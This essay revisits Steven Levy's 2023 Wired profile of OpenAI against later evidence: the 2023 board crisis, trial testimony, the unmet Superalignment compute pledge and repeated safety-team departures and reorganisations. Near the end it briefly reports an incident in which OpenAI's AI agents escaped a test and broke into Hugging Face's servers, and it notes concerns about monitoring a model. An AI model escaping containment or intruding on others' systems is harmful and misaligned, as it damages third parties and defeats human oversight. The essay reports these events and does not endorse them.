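# Steven Levy's "What OpenAI Really Wants" (Wired, 2023) and how it reads after the board crisis

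## What did the article report, and how did Levy get the story?

*What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023) is a long profile of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Steven Levy wrote it for the technology magazine Wired, which published it online on 5 September 2023 and made it the cover story of the October issue. It describes the company shortly before its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, ten weeks after the online publication. Altman was back in the job within days.

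Levy, Wired's editor at large, told Columbia Journalism Review that his first technology story was a 1982 piece about computer hackers for Rolling Stone. He already knew Altman, and C_NCENTRATE, a newsletter that interviewed him about the piece in September 2023, reported that he had been spending a lot of time with Altman and the OpenAI team. OpenAI gave him access because it suited the company; AI firms "want their stories told", he later said. Other magazines got access too. New York magazine ran its own Altman profile that September, and in October Fortune published Robison and Lev-Ram's (2023) *Who is Mira Murati?*, which describes their meeting with OpenAI's chief technology officer in a headquarters conference room that Altman had just left.

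The following account of the article is second-hand. It draws on the C_NCENTRATE interview, a passage that Longreads (a site that recommends long journalism) excerpted, and a response by Alberto Romero in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge.

### OpenAI in 2023

Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In their founding statement, they promised to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders", a line Farrell (2023) quoted in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology* after Altman's firing. The laboratory's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

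Donations turned out not to cover the cost of computing power. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it expected to need billions of dollars and had created a "capped-profit" company to raise the money. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their stake, so someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion.

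The nonprofit's board controlled the capped-profit company and could dismiss its chief executive. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost their money as a result.

Microsoft pledged $1 billion in 2019, and by late 2023 reports put its total at about $13 billion. For that it had a minority economic interest and a licence to the technology, but no control. The licence had an odd limit, which TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* sets out: the board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and at that point Microsoft's existing licences and commercial terms would end. (That term appears to have lapsed in April 2026.)

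ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought all this to public attention, but early in 2023 OpenAI was far from profitable, according to documents seen by the business magazine Fortune. Fortune also noted that Altman kept telling people how unreliable ChatGPT still was. The structure described here lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, still controlled by the nonprofit and 27% owned by Microsoft (Fortune, 2025).

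### What the article contains

The catalogue entry for the audio edition suggests that OpenAI's shift from nonprofit to for-profit is a theme throughout the article. But early readers focused most on its account of the origin of GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT.

Levy got this story from the people who were there. Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, had been trying to build a model that could generate language. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that lets a model relate the words in a passage directly to one another instead of processing them one at a time. Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, immediately saw its value. Radford and his collaborators used it to build GPT-1, whose initials Levy expands as "generatively pretrained transformer".

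The "pretrained" in GPT refers to the first stage of training, in which the model learned from about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure. The researchers then refined it on questions and answers from Quora and thousands of passages from middle-school and high-school exams. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which is far fewer than later models have. Levy reports that it still beat everything before it at understanding language and generating answers.

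The model could also do some kinds of tasks without having seen worked examples of them, which researchers call zero-shot performance. Radford told Levy about a late night at the office when he kept thinking of things the model surely couldn't do, writing a quick test for each, and finding that "it could kind of do x". Levy writes that these abilities still baffle researchers and account for much of the field's queasiness about large language models.

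The anecdote is relevant to safety because Radford found out what his model could do after he had built it, by guessing and checking, and his guesses were too low. If that also holds for much more capable systems, their makers will not know everything the systems can do when they decide whether to release them. Still, this is one man's memory of a night some years earlier, and "kind of" signals only partial success on a test put together in a few minutes, which is weak evidence of a general ability.

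Levy's bracketed aside about OpenAI's mission also drew attention. In 2019 the company had worded that mission as to "build safe AGI". Based on "any number of conversations in the office café", Levy wrote that OpenAI's researchers seemed to find more "raw excitement" in building AGI than in making it safe. He presented this as an impression, but it was one a reporter could get only by spending time at the company, and OpenAI had little reason to volunteer it.

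The article also uses the language of belief. C_NCENTRATE's interviewer mentioned its references to cults and believers, and Romero took "AGI believers" to be the OpenAI staff's own wording. Altman had used similar language, tweeting in July 2022 that "AGI is probably necessary for humanity to survive." Farrell, who was not writing about Levy's piece, argued in November 2023 that the religious comparison breaks down at one point. In Scientology, he wrote, belief and money-making reinforce each other because followers buy more counselling the more they believe. Someone deeply worried about AI has a reason *not* to sell it, but OpenAI was asking its staff to hold the belief and ship the product.

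Levy said he had pushed Altman on how anyone would know that AGI had arrived, and had put the answers, "vague by his own admission", in the story. Nobody else had an agreed test either, and a precise answer might well have been a made-up one. The Charter's definition doesn't settle much, because it leaves open which work counts, how much of it is "most", and who does the measuring. That vagueness might be tolerable in a research goal, but it is a real problem in a contract, and in September 2023 the arrival of AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights under a deal worth billions. As Willison (2026) pointed out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI exists needs "something a little more concrete".

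Levy also covered Altman's 2023 world tour. Fortune (2023) had a reporter at one stop in May, on an itinerary that ran from Rio and Lagos to Berlin and Tokyo. Outside the hall, a protester with a megaphone accused Altman of having a Messiah complex and risking humanity's destruction for his ego. Inside, admirers mobbed him for selfies and startup advice, and a spokesperson said it had been like that nearly everywhere. According to Fortune (2023), a later leg covered countries including Japan, Australia, South Korea, India and Singapore in about two weeks.

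### What Levy added when interviewed

The C_NCENTRATE interview is friendly, and its introduction praises Levy for holding power to account "in a fair way". But some of the questions are pointed, and Levy's answers go further than the quoted lines of the article.

The interviewer asked whether the tour had been all "smoke and handshakes". Levy thought it had done OpenAI a lot of good. It had cemented the company's place at the centre of the AI boom and put Altman in front of hundreds of developers who might build on OpenAI's software. The press was mostly positive and the leaders were respectful. Levy thought it was especially valuable for Altman to make his case to governments then, because they were still working out what to do about AI. These are all benefits to OpenAI, and Levy didn't say what the governments gained.

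He said that Altman had "locked into" a vision of technology making a better future at an early age and pursued it single-mindedly, and that Altman was mature enough to sit through things that bored him for the sake of the mission. He was praising Altman's drive, and did not discuss whether Altman was candid with his colleagues and directors.

The interviewer quoted the café aside back to Levy and asked whether OpenAI could ever be ethical if its developers just wanted to push boundaries. Levy partly defended them. He said they were thinking about consequences and "putting a lot of effort" into making AGI safe, which they believed was possible, even if the idea of superintelligence "gets their blood hot". But he added that some people at OpenAI and other AI companies consider the chance of AGI killing everyone "non-trivial" and have "decided unilaterally" to go ahead anyway.

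Levy gave no names or numbers, so readers can't tell how many researchers "some" meant or what odds they had in mind. The most important word is "unilaterally". A surgeon who thinks an operation carries a small risk of death asks the patient first, but by Levy's account these researchers weighed a risk to everyone and settled the question among themselves.

Asked whether OpenAI was doing anything to avoid the bad ending that cults often come to, Levy described how the company releases its models. He said it had known since GPT-2, the 2019 model whose full version it at first held back, that simply releasing a model might be unwise. Each new model was getting more testing and more red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults. OpenAI did not expect to build perfect guardrails at the start. Its people thought that getting this right partly meant letting many people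 use the models, finding weaknesses that way, and fixing them. "But of course there are no guarantees," Levy said.

This contains a sound argument. A laboratory can't foresee everything that millions of users will try, and a fault does less harm if it shows up in a weak model than in a strong one. But the argument only holds if the faults are survivable. It works for a chatbot that invents a legal case, but not for the extinction that some of the staff feared, because nobody would be left to fix the model. It also doesn't answer the question Levy had been asked, because testing that finds errors in a model won't show a group of people that their shared reasons for building it are wrong.

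On copyright, Levy thought courts or legislators might drastically limit what companies could train on. If that happened, he expected OpenAI and others to "spend a fortune on licensing" while open-source projects and some overseas efforts kept scraping whatever they liked.

Near the end, the interviewer asked, half joking, whether anyone could challenge OpenAI short of putting guns to heads. Levy replied that ChatGPT had pushed the debate about dangerous technologies into the mainstream, and that it was "up to all of us" to decide between drastic attempts to bottle up AI and regulation that balances constraint with innovation. That is hard to reconcile with his remark about researchers who had already decided for everyone. His answer also left out the nonprofit's directors, who had the most direct power over the company. They could remove Altman whenever enough of them agreed to, and in November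 they did. One short answer in a newsletter doesn't show that Levy had overlooked the board, but the board was evidently not the first thing he thought of in September 2023 when asked who could stop OpenAI.

### First readers

Longreads recommended the article on the day it came out. In a short note, it described the piece as the kind of profile Levy had written for much of his career, about a company that might bring about a "seismic technological shift", and said OpenAI was trying to convince the world that its product was not "humanity's final Pandora's Box". It excerpted the GPT-1 passage, including the late night.

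Romero was struck by the same material. He called the feature "wonderful" and a "window to the soul of the company", and credited Levy with describing something that, as far as he knew, had never been published: how it felt from the inside to discover GPT's power. Radford, Sutskever and their colleagues had worked for years on little more than hope before they succeeded, and Romero argued that such an experience becomes so much a part of people's memories and identities that outside criticism can't sway them. He thought this helped to explain why they were so sure superintelligence was near and why OpenAI had made decisions that went against its earlier commitments, though he said it did not justify them. He wrote that holding back GPT-2 looks different to someone who has built it and can't find its limits. He concluded that OpenAI's people "really live in a bubble", "tragically detached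 from the rest of the world".

Romero made this theory conditional on his having read Levy correctly, and that caution is needed. The theory is plausible as psychology. But having been right about GPT when others doubted it is only modest evidence of being right about superintelligence. Romero at times writes as though insiders had knowledge that critics could never have, but Levy's passage shows only that they were convinced. He also writes as if OpenAI's staff all thought alike. The café aside had already suggested that they had different enthusiasms, and Sutskever, one of the two men whose epiphany had so moved Romero, was among the directors who removed Altman that November.

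## What did the board know that the article did not show?

In the summer of 2023, while Levy was working on his profile, Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Mollman (2023) recalled the remark in *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman*, which Fortune published two days after the board fired him.

The board had six members that autumn. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined in November 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra.

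Much of the evidence about what these people knew comes from a lawsuit. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit purpose. Lawyers for both sides questioned most of the people in this story under oath, and the case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026.

### The five days

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board. In a public statement quoted by Fortune, they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and had hindered the board's work. They gave no examples. Brockman quit in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and was soon trying to rehire Altman.

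Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco. The phrase comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026 and quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI #16* (2026). Mowshowitz thought their account did not fit well with Altman's story that he had been ready to accept the firing until other people fought back. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that Altman at one point texted Murati to ask whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

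That weekend the remaining directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever described the talks in a deposition on 1 October 2025, which the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* partly reproduces. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once.

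The directors' silence about their reasons did them a lot of damage. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reconstructed the week from insiders' accounts, and DeepLearning.AI summarised her reporting in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In her version, Murati and other executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, or else the executive team would quit. Sutskever testified that executives warned at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

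That is a defensible reading of the Charter, since the nonprofit's duty was to humanity and the company was only a means of fulfilling it. It was also about the worst thing she could have told people whose jobs were at stake. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these weren't them.

Fortune reported that by Monday more than 500 of the roughly 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Nearly all the employees eventually signed. Sutskever also signed, and publicly regretted his part in the firing. He had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on and was joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive, as chair and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

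So the board could fire Altman, as he had told Bloomberg, but it couldn't keep him out. Mollman quoted a Fortune colleague, Jeremy Kahn, who called the structure "basically a time bomb" because OpenAI had come to rely on Microsoft for most of its cash and computing power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied in court that he had demanded Altman's return, and said he had wanted to steady the company. But he had also prepared to hire Altman and his staff, which made the employees' threat to leave credible whether or not Nadella had demanded Altman's return.

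### What already existed in September 2023

Several of the complaints against Altman were older than Levy's article, and one set was older by years.

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, kept notes on his dealings with Altman, which Farrow and Marantz read. In one episode, Altman told Amodei and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had caught them plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied saying this, and Altman then denied having made the accusation. Altman remembers accusing them only of "political behavior". "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," Amodei wrote. The notes are documentary evidence, but the public has them only through reporters, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival.

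Altman's rise to chief executive also involved a private pact that bears directly on his remark to Bloomberg. According to the New Yorker, he promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if the two of them ever thought it necessary. All three confirmed the pact, though Brockman called it informal and said Altman had volunteered it out of altruism. The directors found out later and were alarmed that their chief executive had in effect chosen a second board for himself.

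Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors had not known beforehand about ChatGPT's release in late 2022: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." In the same interview, reported by Fortune, she accused Altman of withholding information for years and sometimes lying outright. She has since repeated the ChatGPT story under oath, and the Daily Journal quoted her as saying she was "used to" the board not being informed about things.

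Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release made without informing it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but her account supports Toner's. In Altman's favour, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and chief executives don't usually clear previews with their directors. But this board was responsible for overseeing the release of powerful AI, and it was learning about releases at the same time as the public.

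The claims about safety reviews are more serious and rest on weaker evidence. In Hagey's account, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested a model in India without the committee's approval. The New Yorker reports that McCauley heard about the test just after Altman had spent hours briefing the directors, when an employee took her aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach".

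Both are reporters' accounts, and they disagree on a detail. Hagey says the India model was GPT-4, while the New Yorker says it was an early version of ChatGPT. But Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the New Yorker on the record that the missed review was "completely ignored". Hagey also reports that the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which held $175 million. Altman said he made no money from it.

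Altman responded to accusations of this kind in court on 12 May 2026. According to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he called himself honest and trustworthy, blamed "misunderstandings" for the trouble, and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He told the jury that he did not know of some of the specific accusations.

Misunderstanding could explain any one of these episodes. Anyone who briefs directors for hours will leave something out, and people who sat in different meetings may honestly disagree about what a committee approved. Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for all the episodes together, because each one spared Altman an awkward conversation with his board. However, directors who had stopped trusting him would have been more likely to remember episodes that seemed to confirm their distrust.

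Sutskever's doubts also go back to this period. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he collected evidence for about a year before the firing, but according to his deposition, he began collecting screenshots only when the independent directors asked him to. He had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", but he said "planning" was the wrong word, because too many directors were friendly with Altman for it to be feasible. That changed after several of them left the board in quick succession. So while Levy was reporting, Sutskever already wanted Altman gone but had not yet documented his case against him.

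He testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". In recorded testimony, Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was sometimes deceptive with her and set executives against one another. Yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive, and after the firing she pressed the directors to justify it because she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Murati has since founded a competing company, which gives her a motive to criticise Altman, but she probably would not have said she wanted to keep him if she were trying to damage him.

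### What came after publication

The board's case took shape in the autumn. Toner testified that it started when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. He talked to the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. In response, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that begins by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives. He wrote another memo about Brockman, which may be why the New Yorker counted about seventy pages. He sent the Altman memo to the three independent directors in a form that would disappear. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

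The memos contain no single damning fact, as Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. He described small episodes that together convinced people like Sutskever that they could not trust Altman with the technology. In court, Toner similarly described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes a line saying that some directors read the memos as proof that Altman's job put the future of humanity in his hands and that "he could not be trusted".

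The pattern Sutskever described depended on his examples, and OpenAI's lawyer went through them one by one. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. She had also told him that the startup incubator Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, a claim she had heard from another executive. Sutskever had not checked it with that executive. He had not spoken to several of the other people named in the memo, and when the lawyer asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested people for the directors to interview but didn't know whether the directors had talked to any of them.

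This matters because Sutskever and Murati can look like two separate witnesses when, on many points, their accounts come from a single source. The memo is still useful, because a screenshot shows the same words whoever took it, and Sutskever also had some experience of his own. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run.

The best-known example shows both the weakness and the strength of the case. According to the memo, Altman lied to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever admitted that he never asked the lawyer whose opinion was in dispute, and that he still didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

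Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, apparently the same incident. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. The charge now rests on sworn, first-hand testimony rather than hearsay, although it is still her word against his. OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, so the exchange may well have taken place after Levy had finished the article.

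The two sides were also less settled that autumn than they later looked. In October Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. A few weeks later he and Toner both voted to fire Altman. He later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

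### The review and the verdict

The deal that ended the crisis included an investigation. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the result, expressed full confidence in Altman and put him back on the board.

OpenAI's summary of the findings clears Altman less fully than the announcement around it does. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's statement of 17 November had "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons, and that the board had acted within its discretion. It also found that the directors had moved too fast, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that "his conduct did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether his conduct *justified* removal. Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith",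 according to OODA Loop.

The summary helps Altman on one important point. OpenAI wrote that the decision to fire him "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of worries about the pace of development. That contradicts press reports during the crisis, in which anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever had fallen out over how fast to commercialise AI. OpenAI's statement is harder to reconcile with the complaints about the safety committee. Perhaps the directors did not think any particular product was dangerous, but had stopped believing what Altman told them about how OpenAI checked its products. A law firm could fairly call that a matter of trust, but for a board whose purpose was safe AGI it was also a safety problem, and Sutskever said as much in court.

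Outsiders cannot check WilmerHale's reasoning because OpenAI published only the summary. The New Yorker found that directors received the firm's conclusions in oral briefings. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received one, a claim that a person with direct knowledge called "an absolute, outright lie". Toner and McCauley issued their own statement when the review ended. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes them as saying they told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

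The trial didn't settle the matter either. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, as AP reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the jurors never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk hadn't asked the court to decide whether the board was right to fire Altman. His lawyers brought up the firing because it made Altman look untrustworthy. The trial did produce testimony, including some from people with reasons to go easy on OpenAI. Sutskever put his stake in the company at about $7 billion, and had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

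### What could a reporter have found?

By his own account, Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least nine months when Wired published the profile, which used both men as central sources. Nothing Levy said about the piece that month suggests he expected a break.

It is hard to blame Levy for missing this. The memos did not exist yet, and Sutskever, who later worried about leaks even when writing to three fellow directors, was not going to confide in a magazine writer to whom Altman had given access. From the outside, Sutskever and Altman seemed to be getting on, and in July OpenAI had made Sutskever co-leader of its new safety team, Superalignment. Fortune's reporters also missed it when they profiled Murati in October, around the time she was passing screenshots to Sutskever.

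Levy could have found other information. Toner, McCauley and Zilis already knew how the board had heard about ChatGPT, and some employees knew about the India test. The Amodeis and the colleagues who left with them had been out of OpenAI for more than two years and did not need Altman's permission to talk. They might all have refused. Directors have a duty of confidentiality, and Toner did not tell the ChatGPT story publicly until six months after losing her seat.

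Still, a reporter could have asked a director how she learned about ChatGPT without accusing anyone of much. Altman was citing the board's power to fire him as a reason to trust OpenAI, and to test that, a reporter had to ask the directors how much he told them.

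## What happened to the safety promises and the people behind them?

In July 2023, two months before Wired published the profile, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to safety research over four years. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, to work out within that time how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it had no solution yet. Its existing methods depended on people supervising a model, and people can't reliably supervise something much smarter than they are. The team therefore planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and check that it was trustworthy, partly by training some models to misbehave and seeing whether the tests caught them. It would then use vast amounts of computing power to have the AI researcher work on the problem.

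### What the Superalignment team received

The pledge was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, according to the New Yorker investigation that Mowshowitz quotes. Leike told the magazine that the team had also been "a pretty effective retention tool" for OpenAI's researchers.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the team who said it never got close to 20%. The team drew on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reset every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told The New Yorker that it had between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI kept the better hardware for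 work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

The wording of the pledge left OpenAI some room in how to meet it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and most of it in the fourth year. If most of it was due in the fourth year, OpenAI had not yet broken the pledge by the spring of 2024. The announcement also said that OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute", so the company could have counted safety work done elsewhere. The New Yorker's estimate may also be a share of everything OpenAI had at the time, whereas the pledge was a share of what it had in July 2023.

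But the New Yorker reports that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. An executive who thought the computing power was coming later is unlikely to have said that. OpenAI then closed the team about ten months into its four-year timeline.

The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's troubles started. Five said the chip shortage got worse after the board crisis, while one said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If that source is right, the shortage can't simply have been a punishment for Sutskever's vote against Altman. But the vote did lead to the team losing Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. He never returned to work after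 Altman did.

### Leike's reasons and OpenAI's reply

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted both farewells in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Sutskever said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial", which is hard to reconcile with the memos he had written about Altman about six months earlier. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

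Polite farewells from OpenAI staff were weak evidence at the time. Kahn reported that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement not to criticise it, or lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention this clause. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, was "genuinely embarrassed", and would have it changed. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Leike criticised the company anyway, but readers can't tell how many others stayed quiet to keep their shares.

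OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was reassigning them. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in a joint post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They wrote that OpenAI did not yet know when its models would meet its safety bar for release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They also favoured rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building over theoretical work on future ones.

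This is close to the release-and-fix approach Levy described in September 2023. But the Superalignment team existed because OpenAI itself expected human supervision to fail once models became much smarter than people. The reply did not explain why the company no longer needed a separate team for that problem.

There is a case for spreading safety researchers across a company, because they can influence a model earlier if they work alongside the people training it. Two weeks after the resignations, Holmes noted in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI had moved the researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping them in a separate group, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who are spread out also have a harder time getting chips for work that no product needs, which had been Leike's complaint.

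### How many left, and why

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, gave the best-known count of departures. He told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of future AGI and that only about 16 remained by August. Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder, who went to Anthropic.

This is one former employee's estimate, and it covers only the staff who worked on long-term risks, not the others who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models. Two months later, Meyer (2024) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, which is a much broader claim if it rests on the same count.

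Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who left, but he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unprepared for it. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up". He had thought of leaving before the board crisis, and said that the removal of safety-minded directors "sealed the deal". He also said that some of the remaining researchers were doing similar work on other teams. Goldman noted that prominent AI scientists such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun considered the whole concern about AI's threat to humanity overblown. Someone who agrees with them would see less harm in the departures.

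Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024 for several reasons. He led AGI Readiness, a team that advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI, and OpenAI disbanded the team when he left. Meyer reported that Brundage objected to growing limits on what he could publish, and thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he didn't work in the industry. Meyer also suggested that Brundage had a more ordinary motive, since OpenAI had hired senior policy staff who took over parts of his job, and his economics researchers were about to report to somebody else. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that each of the reasons he listed had played some part.

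He left on good terms. OpenAI offered him funding and early access to its models, and he showed Altman a draft of his farewell post. The post still said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, they dissolved the team responsible for saying the company was unprepared even though they agreed with that assessment.

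### The later safety teams

OpenAI has kept reorganising its safety work since then. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the Mission Alignment team Superalignment's successor. OpenAI disbanded that team in February 2026, after 16 months, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Later that year, the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, left.

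Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the merger would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research division has less power to delay a launch than one that reports separately. Chen's arrangement may well help while a model is in training, but the critics are worried about what happens when the research division wants to release it.

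In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assesses whether models could cause catastrophes. The report was widely repeated, but it was wrong, or at least overstated. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) first repeated the story and then apologised for inaccurate information. OpenAI said the team still existed, with leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget understood that the only change was that the head of Preparedness no longer held the post.

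The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* described a bigger change, in which separate staff were responsible for biological and cyber risk and "no single team now holds the whole picture". It also found that nobody appeared to have lost a job. If all the leaders report to Jain, at least one person still sees the whole picture. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a level the company called critical, so somebody there was still measuring risks and acting on the results.

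The New Yorker's reporters asked to interview OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, meaning work to prevent AI from destroying humanity. According to Tech Brew, a newsletter that summarised the investigation, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The representative's reply is weak evidence about what the researchers do, since the representative may have been confused, but in July 2023 any spokesperson could have named the Superalignment team.

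### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were researchers who had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine it. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

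The three published a joint letter on 8 October, along with separate explanations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Wang of opening an executive's email. Wang said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it after she asked.

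Balesni believed that all three had been fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, had reported concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. The three denied leaking those concerns. They wrote that such abrupt firings were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

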